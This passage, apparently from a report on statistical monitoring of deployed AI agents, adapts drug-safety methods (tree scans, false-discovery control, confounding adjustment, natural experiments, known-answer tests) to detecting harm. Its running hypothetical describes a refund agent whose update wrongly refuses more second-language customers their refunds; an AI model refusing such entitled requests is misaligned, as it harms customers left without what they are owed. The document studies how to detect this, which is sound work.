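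The tree can contain things other than diagnoses. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* scans the family tree of the Covid-19 virus for variants that are spreading in New York City. The refund company could build its tree from customers' language, their task and the type of harm.

Suppose auditors check a random tenth of all customers, which would be a large job, and look for wrongful refusals, wrong amounts and long delays. This includes 10,000 second-language writers, who would normally suffer 200 harms, half of them wrongful refusals. After the update they suffer 250. The table shows part of the tree, scored with the MaxSPRT formula:

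| Language | Task | Type of harm | Expected | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | All | All | 200 | 250 | 5.8 |
| Second | Late parcel | All | 100 | 125 | 2.9 |
| Second | Late parcel | Wrongful refusal | 50 | 75 | 5.4 |
| Second | Faulty goods | All | 60 | 75 | 1.7 |
| Second | Faulty goods | Wrongful refusal | 30 | 45 | 3.2 |
| Second | Cancelled order | All | 40 | 50 | 1.2 |
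| Second | Cancelled order | Wrongful refusal | 20 | 30 | 2.2 |
| First | All | All | 3,800 | 3,800 | 0 |

*Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* uses a version of the formula that compares each branch with the rest of the tree, which makes little difference for branches this small.

The highest score is 5.8, but the highest of many scores will be fairly high even if nothing is wrong. A computer therefore generates, say, 9,999 random datasets in which every branch has its normal rate of harm. It scores the whole tree for each dataset and records the highest score. If 99 of these 9,999 scores are at least 5.8, the p-value is (99 + 1) / 10,000, or 1%. Because the highest real score is compared with the highest score from each random dataset, the test accounts for every branch searched, including branches nested within others.

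This small tree has 27 branches, and an alarm at the 5% level would require a score of roughly 4. The scan would therefore detect the harm. But it would point to second-language writers in general, or to refusals over late parcels, when the problem is wrongful refusals for every task. No branch contains exactly those cases, because the tree divides customers by task before it divides them by harm.

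If the company put the type of harm above the task, one branch would hold all wrongful refusals among second-language writers. That branch would have 150 refusals where 100 were expected, which gives a score of 10.8. In a tree with 1,000 branches, where an alarm requires a score of about 7, only this second arrangement would reveal the harm. The company could scan both trees, as long as the simulations covered both.

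TreeScan's results in Sentinel have been disappointing so far. The FDA ran three pilots in 2022. The alerts for semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, included the known side effects nausea and constipation, but also obesity and sleep apnea, which are common among people who take it to lose weight. The scans then became routine. By the time of the Sentinel Operations Center's assessment, the FDA had formally investigated alerts from two of them and closed both investigations at the first stage.

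*Enhancing Drug Safety Surveillance* (Michnick, Herity and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alert for gallstones in a scan of about 21,000 courses of risankizumab, a drug for psoriasis and Crohn's disease. Patients' records suggested that the diagnosis codes came from orders for medical imaging, not from new illness. Two other scans of the drug, with different designs, raised no alert. A refund company could make the same kind of mistake if its staff entered "refund error" as the reason for opening a case before anyone had checked whether there was one.

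TreeScan has produced many candidate safety signals outside Sentinel. In *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies, 33 of which reported significant findings. These findings still need confirmation, because TreeScan is as vulnerable to confounding as other screening methods. One simulation study in the review found that small samples could inflate the false alarm rate, because some outcomes never occur in the background data. This would be a problem for small groups of users.

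### Two and a half thousand false alarms a week

A company that doesn't use a tree may test every metric for every group. Suppose it tracks 50 metrics for each of 1,000 groups and tests all 50,000 combinations every week at the 5% level. About 2,500 will raise a false alarm. If ten effects are real and each has an 80% chance of detection, about eight alarms will be true. Only about one alarm in 300 would then reflect a real effect, and after a few weeks most teams would stop investigating them.

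The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. Each of the 50,000 tests must then reach p = 0.000001, and the chance of even one false alarm in a week is at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ (its rank / number of tests) × 5%

Every test up to that point raises an alarm. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019, with the other six above 0.2. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so all four raise alarms. Bonferroni would apply the 0.005 limit to every test, so only the first would raise an alarm.

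The table compares the methods on the 50,000 weekly tests. A single test has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The last two columns assume larger effects, of 5 standard errors.

| | True alarms, ordinary effects | True alarms, large effects | False alarms, large effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Bonferroni | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.2 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

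Benjamini-Hochberg is clearly better when several effects are large. For ordinary effects, both corrections remove nearly all the true alarms along with the false ones. The company would do better to collect more data before deciding. Three weeks of data raise an effect of 2.8 standard errors to about 4.9, and Benjamini-Hochberg would then find about six of the ten, with well under one false alarm.

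In an A/B test, the company can calculate how many more customers a correction requires. For the rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, with 80% power and half of customers on each version:

| Number of tests (Bonferroni) | Group members needed in each arm | Time if the group is 5% of customers | Time if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,700 | 5 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 23,700 | 2 weeks | 2 years |
| 50,000 | 32,400 | 3 weeks | 2.7 years |

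Testing 1,000 groups instead of one triples the required sample, but a further fiftyfold increase in the number of tests adds only about a third. A company can therefore search widely for harms to its larger groups. For a group that makes up 0.1% of customers, the test is already very slow, and the correction for multiple tests makes it too slow to be useful, so it makes sense to choose a few small groups in advance and test them separately.

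Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but monitoring produces new ones every week. Applying it separately each week does not limit the false discovery rate over a year. In a week with no real harm, the procedure still allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over fifty such weeks, two or three would have false alarms. If the other two weeks of the year each produced one true alarm, more than half of the year's alarms could be false.

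Online methods control the false discovery rate over the whole sequence of tests, even though each test is decided as it arrives, before the later results are available. Under one such method, LOND, the company divides the 5% among all the tests it plans and multiplies each test's share by one plus the number of alarms so far. With 100 new tests a week, or 5,200 a year, the limit for each test is about 0.00001 until the first alarm, which is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for the entire year. After three alarms the limit is 0.00004. The limit can rise because one more false alarm matters less when there are already several alarms.

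These rules suit a stream of new questions, such as one A/B test after another. When a company tests the same group on the same metric every week, however, each test reuses most of the earlier data. The company could instead run one sequential test for each combination of group and metric, and apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the current results. *A New Framework for Online Testing of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (Yu, Lu and Song, 2020) explains that p-values from sequential tests can replace ordinary ones in such procedures.

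Yu and colleagues also propose a sequential test that checks whether a new version has any effect, including effects that vary with users' recorded traits. One such test per metric could replace 1,000 tests of separate groups, and the company would look for the affected group only after an alarm. The guarantee against false alarms is approximate and depends on large samples. A test of many traits at once can also miss a harm that involves only one of them.

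### Overlapping groups and related metrics

The calculations so far treat the 50,000 tests as unrelated, but a customer belongs to many groups at once. If the update harms second-language writers, it also raises the rate in subgroups of them, such as those on phones, under 30, or returning clothes. One harm might set off 40 true alarms. At a false discovery rate of 5%, Benjamini-Hochberg would permit about two false alarms alongside them. If those two concern unrelated groups, a team that sorted the 42 alarms into separate problems would find one real problem and two false ones.

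Alarms can also point to the wrong trait. Suppose customers who write in a second language are wrongly refused more often, and they make up 10% of phone users but only 5% of all customers. This could raise phone users' rate of wrongful refusals from 1.0% to 1.05%, even if the phone itself has no effect. With enough data the difference would be statistically significant, and engineers might spend a week examining the phone app. Comparing phone users with other customers within each language group would show that the device made no difference.

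Metrics also overlap, since refusals, appeals, repeat contacts and complaints all rise when the agent wrongly refuses more people. Bonferroni is still valid but stricter than necessary, because 50 related metrics may contain only as much information as ten unrelated ones. The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. A version that works for any correlation divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of tests. For 50,000 tests, the divisor is about 11.

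Correlation also makes false alarms come in bursts. The average stays at 2,500 a week, but there may be 500 in most weeks and 20,000 in the week when a courier strike delays everyone's parcels. Simulations like TreeScan's can reproduce the overlap between groups. To also account for related metrics, the company would have to shuffle customers between the two versions in the data from an A/B test, keeping each customer's metrics together.

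### Business metrics as stand-ins for harm

All these methods assume that the metric measures harm. Companies seldom audit a large sample of their agent's decisions, but they do track business metrics for every customer. More wrongful refusals would probably affect these metrics as follows:

| Business metric | Likely change | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid in refunds | falls | looks like a saving |
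| Conversations closed without staff | may rise | includes customers who gave up |
| Complaints | rises or falls | customers who leave stop complaining |
| Average rating | falls slightly | few customers give one |
| Repeat contacts about the same order | rises | misses customers who accept the refusal |
| Refusals overturned on appeal | rises | some groups rarely appeal |
| Payments disputed with the bank | rises | arrives weeks later |
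| Customers who stop buying | rises | people leave for many other reasons |

The first two can improve as the harm grows. At $40 each, the 500 extra wrongful refusals a month would save the company $20,000. A team whose target is to close more conversations without staff might adopt the change that caused the refusals.

Complaints can be just as misleading. Suppose that, before the update, the agent wrongly refused 1,000 second-language writers a month, of whom 20% complained and 10% left for another shop. The new version wrongly refuses 1,500 a month, but it sounds more final, so only 10% complain and 20% leave. Monthly complaints fall from 200 to 150, while departures rise from 100 to 300. The next month's figures look even better because the people most likely to have another bad experience are no longer customers.

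Departures do rise with wrongful refusals, but they are a very noisy measure. Suppose instead that the update doesn't change how customers react, and that 20% of those it wrongly refuses leave. The 500 extra refusals then cause 100 extra departures. If 5% of the group would leave in any month anyway, the monthly departure rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%. To detect that rise, an A/B test would need about 750,000 group members in each arm, almost 100 times as many as a test that counted wrongful refusals directly, and it would take 15 months.

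Most of that increase comes from dilution, because only one in five harmed customers affects the metric. This multiplies the required sample by 5², or 25. The many unrelated departures then multiply it by about four.

A metric that reflects fewer of the harmed people can therefore be more useful if it rarely changes for other reasons. Suppose 10% of wrongly refused customers dispute the payment with their bank, and 0.05% of customers do so for unrelated reasons. The group's dispute rate then rises from 0.15% to 0.20%. The A/B test would need about 110,000 group members in each arm, which would take just over two months, even though only half as many harmed customers dispute a payment as leave.

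However, disputes take time to arrive. The group would eventually file 200 disputes over the first month's purchases, compared with 150 before the update. If the company checks when only half have arrived, it will see 100 and may conclude that disputes have fallen by a third. The study of Covid-19 vaccines in American children avoided this error by reducing the expected number of events to allow for insurance claims that had not yet come in. With the same adjustment, the company would compare the 100 disputes with an expected 75, which gives a MaxSPRT score of 3.8. The complete data would give 7.5, so the delay halves the strength of the evidence.

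Late changes to old records also cause problems. A bank may reject a dispute after the company has counted it, or staff may reclassify a refusal. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume that data already tested will not change. The company could wait until most records are final, but more customers would lose money in the meantime.

A small audit can show which metrics to watch. Staff can look for wrongful refusals in random samples, then count how many of the affected customers in each group appealed, disputed the payment or left. If second-language writers seldom appeal, the company should compare their appeals with their own earlier figures, as with harm reports.

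## Changes in user mix and other sources of confounding

A rate of harm can rise or fall while the agent stays the same, because different people have started using it. Suppose that 3% of an agent's new users complain in a given month, compared with 1% of its established users. The overall rate then depends on how many users are new:

| | Share of users who are new | New users' rate | Established users' rate | Overall rate |
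|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| After an advertising campaign | 40% | 3% | 1% | 1.8% |
| After a harmful update | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1.3% |

The campaign raises the overall complaint rate by almost 30%, although neither group fares any worse. The update makes new users complain a third more often, but there are fewer of them by then, so the overall rate ends up lower than at the start.

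Looking at one group separately doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the mix inside the group can change too. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 3% of second-language writers who report damaged goods and 0.5% of those who report late parcels. If damaged goods make up 20% of the group's requests, its overall rate is 1.0%. If a sale of glassware in a neighbouring country raises that share to 40%, the overall rate rises to 1.5%. The update in the refund example causes the same rise, but here the agent hasn't changed.

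### Why an agent's users differ from other people

Experience and task are confounders, meaning factors that affect both the use of an agent and the risk of harm. There are many other confounders because people choose when to use an agent and what for. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* gives the example of someone who loses a job, and who might then start using ChatGPT to edit cover letters and spend more time searching for jobs online. ChatGPT did not cause the extra searching.

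People in difficulty may also use AI more. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 people from spring 2025. Daily users of AI had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. The ratio was 1.54 at ages 45 to 64 and 1.32 at ages 25 to 44, with no clear association among younger or older adults. AI use could be harming mainly people in these two age groups, but Perlis and colleagues stress that depression may equally well lead people to use AI more. Only 214 of the daily users were under 25 and 155 were 65 or over, so the survey could also have missed an association at those ages.

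Some evidence suggests that distress comes before AI use. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another US survey, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

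The purpose of use also matters. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, overall frequency of use was unrelated to depressive symptoms. Students who used AI to search for information had fewer symptoms, while those who used it for companionship or help with writing had more. A monitoring team that recorded only frequency would miss these differences.

Companies' decisions also introduce confounders. Paid plans often come with stronger models, so customers with less money may get a weaker model, and they may also differ in other ways. Updates may coincide with a holiday season, a marketing campaign or an unrelated fault. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) describes such a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the week after the Opus 4.7 model was released in April 2026, a quality problem affected both the new model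 and its predecessor. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the problem would have looked like an effect of the new model.

### Confounding by indication

In drug safety, the best-known form of this problem is confounding by indication, in which the reason for prescribing a drug is linked to the suspected harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller that doctors tend to choose for patients already at risk of stomach bleeding. These patients bleed more often than others, so the drugs can seem to cause bleeding even if they don't.

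A study of antidepressants shows how large the effect can be. In *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour*, Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021) followed 538,577 people in Sweden who started taking SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, and compared each person's risk of attempting suicide or dying by suicide at different times. The risk peaked in the month before treatment, at 7.35 times its level a year earlier. In the first month of treatment, it was 4.47 times the level a year earlier but only 0.62 times the level in the month before treatment. Because people seek treatment when they are at their worst, the drugs look dangerous when the baseline is a year earlier and protective when it is the month before treatment.

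The choice of method also affected whether a harm to one group appeared. According to a treatment guideline, the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, randomized trials together show that antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal behaviour below age 25, have no effect on it between 25 and 65, and lower it from 65. By contrast, Lagerberg and colleagues found much the same pattern at every age, with no sign of a special risk to young people.

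*Effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor treatment following diagnosis of depression* reported results closer to those of the trials. It compared people who started an SSRI within 28 days of a depression diagnosis with people who had the diagnosis but did not start one. Among those who started an SSRI, the risk was 2.90 times as high at ages 6 to 17 and 1.59 times as high at 18 to 24, with no evidence of an increase at older ages. The comparison may still be biased, because doctors may have prescribed sooner to the most severely ill young people.

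People usually have a reason for opening a chatbot, even though they don't need a prescription as they would for many drugs. If someone starts talking to an AI companion the week after a bereavement, their later grief is not evidence that the companion harmed them.

### Standardizing to a fixed mix

The simplest remedy for a changing user mix is to calculate what the overall rate would have been if the mix had stayed the same:

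standardized rate = sum over all groups of (fixed share of the group × its current rate)

With new users fixed at 20%, the opening example becomes:

| | Overall rate | Standardized rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.4% | 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4% |
| After an advertising campaign | 1.8% | 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4% |
| After a harmful update | 1.3% | 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6% |

Standardizing removes the false signal and reveals the real harm, but the result can depend on the user mix chosen. Suppose the update also lowered established users' rate from 1.0% to 0.8%. With new users fixed at 20%, the standardized rate would rise slightly, from 1.40% to 1.44%. With new users fixed at 10%, it would fall from 1.20% to 1.12%. Because a standardized rate is still an average, the company should also look at the rate in each group.

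Standardization assumes that the kind of people in each group stays the same over time. New users who arrive through an advertisement may be less patient than those who found the agent themselves, and if they complain at 5% instead of 3%, the standardized rate rises even though the agent hasn't changed. Dividing users into smaller groups helps only until each group has too few cases to give a reliable rate. If the refund company divided second-language writers by ten tasks, four devices, five levels of experience and two countries, it would have 400 cells and, at 1,000 wrongful refusals a month, an average of 2.5 refusals in each.

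### Finding comparable users

Propensity scores let analysts adjust for many traits without dividing users into hundreds of cells. A user's score is the probability that someone with their recorded traits would be using the new version. Analysts estimate it with a statistical model and compare users with similar scores. Alternatively, they give each user of the new version a weight of 1/score and everyone else a weight of 1/(1 − score).

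Suppose 80 of 100 heavy users and 20 of 100 light users have the new version. Heavy users of the new version each get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and light users of it get 1/0.2 = 5, so each group counts as 100 people. The same calculation balances the users of the old version. But the method balances only the traits used to calculate the score, and an agent's operator seldom knows why somebody started using it.

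*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used propensity scores to match 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about their Replika, a companion chatbot, with people who posted about other chatbots, about voice assistants, or about no AI at all. The scores took account of how often people had posted, which words they used and how much distress they expressed. In the year after their first post in a Replika forum, the Replika users' expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more than those of any of the three comparison groups.

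A recent bereavement or breakup could explain at least part of this result. It might lead someone to start using Replika and also make them lonelier over the following months, but a score based largely on the previous year's posts would hardly reflect it. One of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had lost a partner and chose a chatbot character that resembled her.

The starting date is another weakness, because a first post in a forum is not a first conversation with Replika. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet describe a similar problem in other researchers' work, which dated each scientist's adoption of AI from the first paper that seemed to involve it. Scientists are more likely to have such a paper in a month when they publish a lot, so their output can seem to rise after the assigned adoption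 date even if AI has no effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) replies that a positive association persists in four designs that avoid the problem. A company can usually get the true date of first use from its logs.

Comparing users of one version with people who use another version at the same time removes the effects of seasons, news and marketing that reach both groups equally. Drug researchers similarly compare patients who take different drugs for the same illness. *Evaluation of the risk of cardiovascular events with clarithromycin* (Root, Wong and colleagues, 2016) studied patients who were all receiving treatment for the same stomach bacterium. Of these, 26,029 received treatment that included the antibiotic clarithromycin, and 2,523 received other drugs.

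After propensity score adjustment, patients who took clarithromycin had heart attacks at 0.75 times the rate of patients who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Their rate of irregular heart rhythms was only 0.37 times as high, which is implausible. When Root and colleagues instead compared patients with themselves, the ratio for irregular rhythms in the first year was 1.24 (interval 0.92 to 1.68). They argue that such disagreement between designs may indicate bias. The propensity score comparison also included only 20 cases among patients who did not take clarithromycin.

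This approach assumes that people's choice of version is unrelated to their risk, but users may give the strongest model their hardest tasks. Hua compared code changes that developers had made with Claude Fable 5 and with Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Developers accepted the weaker model's changes into their projects 2.6 percentage points more often. Among changes by the same developer in the same project, the gap was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance.

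Sometimes the system chooses which model answers a request. On another benchmark, a fifth of Fable 5's runs switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. If this also happened in ordinary use, logs would show Opus answering an unusually large number of sensitive requests, and any harm that followed would be attributed to Opus.

### Comparing people with themselves

Self-controlled designs compare different periods in the same person's life, which removes confounding by any trait that stays constant, including traits nobody recorded. In the self-controlled case series, analysts study people who suffered the harm and compare its rate during exposure with its rate at other times. If the refund company's second-language writers suffer 1,000 wrongful refusals in the month before the update and 1,500 in the month after, the ratio is 1.5. Language, income and temperament can't explain the increase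 because they are the same in both months.

*Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that these designs work best for sudden harms with a known date and for exposures whose effects soon pass. They would suit a wrong payment better than a gradual loss of confidence. The designs also require that nothing else about the person changes. This often fails for AI because people learn, so someone who was a new user before the update may be an established user after it. In the opening example, suppose the update doubles established users' complaint rate from 1% to 2%. People who went from new to established would still complain less than before, at 2% instead of 3%, so the update would look like an improvement.

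The harm must also not affect whether users are exposed later. Suppose an update is harmless and the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 second-language writers in the month before it and 1,000 in the month after, but 20% of those refused in the first month leave before the update. If the company studies only customers who used both versions, it will count 800 refusals before the update and 1,000 after, a false increase of 25%.

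*A self-controlled case series study to measure the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* had this problem because people who tested positive could not attend the British sporting and cultural events it covered. It therefore started each person's observation at the event and compared the days soon afterwards with later ones. This works when the risk passes within days, but an update to an AI agent can keep causing harm until the company replaces it.

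A related method, the case-crossover design, checks whether people were more likely to be exposed just before a harm than at an earlier time. Rapid growth in AI use can bias its results. Suppose 20% of people use an agent in a given week in June and 30% do in a given week in December, and that use in one week is independent of use in the other. Among people who had a stroke in December, 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% would have used the agent only in the December week and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% only in the June week. The odds ratio would be 24/14 = 1.7 even if the agent had no effect on strokes. Bots and colleagues describe a correction that divides this ratio by the same ratio among people who had no stroke. It assumes that AI use grew equally fast in both groups.

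### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Difference-in-differences combines a comparison over time with a comparison between groups:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose an update raised the rate of wrongful refusals by 0.5 percentage points among second-language writers only, and a courier strike in the same month raised it by 0.3 points among all customers. The rate would go from 1.0% to 1.8% among second-language writers and from 1.0% to 1.3% among everyone else. Subtracting the second change from the first gives 0.5 points, the true effect of the update.

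The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This can fail just because they start at different levels. If the strike doubled everyone's rate, a group that began at 2% would rise by two points and a group that began at 1% by one point, which would look like an extra harm of one point to the first group. The groups' trends may also have been diverging already. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared forums for factual questions with forums for personal support. The two kinds of forum had been diverging before ChatGPT existed, at rates close to the effects the researchers wanted to measure.

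A natural experiment can make the assumption more believable, because an outside event changes people's access to AI regardless of their wishes. Italy's data protection authority created one when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the start of April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) both compared the public work on GitHub, a code-sharing site, of software developers in Italy and other European countries.

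| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | over 36,000 | 88,022 before matching |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | 4 working days before the ban and 4 after it began | 8 weeks before, 4 during and 4 after |
| Less experienced developers | accounts opened in 2017 or later | newest quarter of accounts |
| Effect on all developers | no clear change in output | output fell by 6.4% |
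| Effect on the less experienced | 1.9 points more likely to produce something on a given day (average 23%) | output fell by 15.2% |
| Effect on the more experienced | no clear change in output | no clear change in output |

In the first study, losing ChatGPT seems to have helped less experienced developers, so ChatGPT may have been harming them while the average looked normal. In the second, less experienced developers suffered most from losing it. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period the first study covered. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also estimate that total output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban than in the week before, and Kreitmeir and Raschky studied almost the same days. The choice of countries, the matching of developers and the measure of output may all have contributed.

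The evidence for a difference between groups is also weaker than the table suggests. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's figures, the effect on output differs by 2.7 points between less and more experienced developers, with a 95% interval of −0.2 to 5.7, which includes zero. Their evidence on quality is somewhat better. Project owners accepted more of the less experienced developers' proposed changes during the ban, and this effect differs significantly from the effect on experienced developers. Neither study could identify which developers had used ChatGPT, and searches for ways around the ban jumped in Italy. The two results together don't establish whether ChatGPT helped or harmed beginners.

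### Newer natural experiments

A similar experiment occurred in 2026, when a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June. Hua followed 297 developers who had used the model and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout. The Fable 5 users merged 1.4 percentage points more of their code changes within a week when the model was available than during the suspension (interval −1.4 to 4.3).

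An advantage of this study is that access was restored after the suspension, so any effect should have appeared twice, in opposite directions. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5's release. The developers did not have the model in either period, yet the estimated difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to 1.1), larger than the main result, though both could be chance. Before the release, developers already merged about 93% of their changes, mostly without anyone else's approval, so there was little room for improvement. The study is also too small to reveal harm to a minority, since 5% of the 297 developers is only about 15 people.

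The suspension affected the records as well as the developers. Hua identified the model from a line in the description of each change, and fewer descriptions contained that line during the suspension. A weekly count of changes with that line would therefore have shown a false drop in work.

Outages are shorter but much more frequent. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He compares stock trading during 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, days with major disruption at four AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. An outage works like a brief dechallenge for every user at once, but only for harms that stop soon after use does. The cause of the outage also has to be unrelated to the outcome,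 which is doubtful if the cause is heavy demand during a market panic.

If no such event is available, researchers can look for something else that affects who uses AI. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used American households' browsing before ChatGPT's release to predict which would adopt it. Adoption increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive tasks. This method assumes that earlier browsing habits affect later behaviour only through ChatGPT use, which the data can't fully confirm.

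### Staged rollouts

A company can create its own comparison by releasing an update in stages. Suppose the refund company gives the update to another fifth of its customers each week. In the first week, about 5,000 second-language writers use the new version and 20,000 use the old one. The company would expect 75 wrongful refusals among the 5,000 instead of 50, and would detect the difference about three times in four. If the rate then rises in each later set of customers in the week they get the update, a season or a marketing campaign is unlikely to be the cause.

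The order of release must not depend on the customers' risk. Random assignment ensures this, but a company may prefer to start with volunteers or the country where it expects the fewest problems. Frequent updates are another difficulty. If a company released a new version every week, five versions would be in use at once by the fifth week.

An ordinary difference-in-differences calculation can mislead when an update is released in stages. It may compare customers who get the update later with those who already have it, although the harm to the earlier customers may still be growing. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), which studied a writing tool available only in some countries, used a method that estimates the effect separately for each group and starting date. The tool changed the wording of petitions but not their results.

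### Adjusting for too much

After so many confounders, it is tempting to adjust for every variable in the database. But some of those variables may be part of how the agent causes harm. Suppose a companion app gives a random half of its users an update that makes conversations harder to leave. The share of heavy users rises from 10% to 30%, and heavy use causes distress:

| | Heavy users | Distress among heavy users | Distress among light users | Overall distress |
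|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| New version | 30% | 5% | 1% | 2.2% |

The update raises distress by more than half. If an analyst adjusts for usage after the update, the difference disappears, because heavy users fare worse than light users but each group fares the same on both versions. Usage is a mediator, a step between the update and the harm, so the adjusted figure measures only harm the update causes other than by making people use the app more.

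Dividing harms by messages instead of by users can lead to the same mistake. If heavy users send 100 messages a month and light users send 10, the update nearly doubles the total number of messages. Distress per message then falls by about a fifth, so the harmful version looks safer.

The usual rule is to adjust only for what was true before the person got the update, such as their usage in the previous month. This rule is harder to follow in self-controlled designs, where analysts may adjust for factors that change over time. Bots and colleagues warn against adjusting for such a factor when it is also a mediator.

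The user mix can be a mediator: an update can change who uses the agent, which in turn changes the complaint rate. In the opening example, new users' share fell to 10% after the harmful update, perhaps because the update drove many of them away. Standardization restores new users' earlier share in the calculation, but it uses the complaint rate of those who stayed. Users who left no longer complain, so even the standardized rate of 1.6% may be too low. To correct for this, the company would have to follow everyone who was using the agent on the day of the update, including those who never came back.

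## Testing the methods against known answers

After adjusting for confounders, analysts can't tell from the result alone whether any bias remains, but they can check by running the same method on questions whose answers they already know. The researchers who built weekly monitoring at the Vaccine Safety Datalink tried it on an old whooping cough vaccine, which earlier studies had linked to more seizures than its replacement. Davis reports that the old vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over the years, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data.

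### Real and absent side effects

The best-known test of this kind for drugs came from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), an American research project. Its reference set contains 165 positive controls, which pair a drug with a side effect it is believed to cause, and 234 negative controls, which are pairs for which the researchers found no evidence of a link. The pairs cover 181 drugs and four conditions: heart attack, bleeding in the stomach or gut, acute liver injury, and acute kidney injury. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* describes how OMOP compiled the pairs from the medical literature and product labels, and uses them to test disproportionality in the World Health Organization's database of reports.

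OMOP measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen real effect a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Replication of the OMOP experiment in Europe* (2013) describes a repeat of the American experiment on health records from Denmark, Italy and the Netherlands, through the European network EU-ADR. It reports AUCs above 0.8 for some analyses, similar to the American results. Self-controlled designs did best in both experiments.

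A method with an AUC of 0.8 can still miss most real effects if its threshold is set to keep false alarms low. If the scores of real and absent effects follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the absent effects will flag only about a third of the real ones. In the OMOP set, that would be about 54 of the 165 real effects and 12 of the 234 absent ones.

A method can also rank effects well while getting their size wrong. *Empirical performance of a self controlled cohort method* (2013) reports AUCs above 0.76 for the best settings in every database and condition, but the estimates were highly biased. If a method doubles every ratio, the order stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. A company could use such a method to decide what to investigate first, but not to estimate how many people its agent had harmed.

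Smaller effects are harder to distinguish from no effect. Ryan and Schuemie (2013), in *Evaluating performance of risk identification methods through a large-scale simulation*, added side effects of known size to simulated health records. Every design had an AUC above 0.90 when the drug at least doubled the risk, but for smaller increases no method perfectly separated drugs with a real effect from those without one. The 50% increase in the refund example is in this harder range.

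Many real effects are also too rare to test in a single organisation's data. *Using Rich Data on Comorbidities in Case-Control Study Design* applied the OMOP set to one hospital's records and kept only pairs with at least a 50% chance of detecting a near doubling of the odds. This left 52 of the 165 pairs with a real effect and 42 of the 234 without one.

The known answers are uncertain, because an outcome that nobody has linked to a drug may still turn out to be a side effect. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* uses a newer set of 104 positive and 58 negative controls. To reduce the risk of error, its researchers accepted an outcome as a negative control for a drug only if no drug in the same class listed it as a side effect.

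Coste, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, reviewed 101 studies of signal detection in health records, 25 of which measured accuracy. No method was best for all drugs and outcomes. A bigger limitation for the refund company is that the OMOP set consists of drug-condition pairs and has no entry for a side effect confined to one group of patients, so a method's AUC on this set doesn't show how well it would find harm to second-language writers.

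### How often absent effects look real

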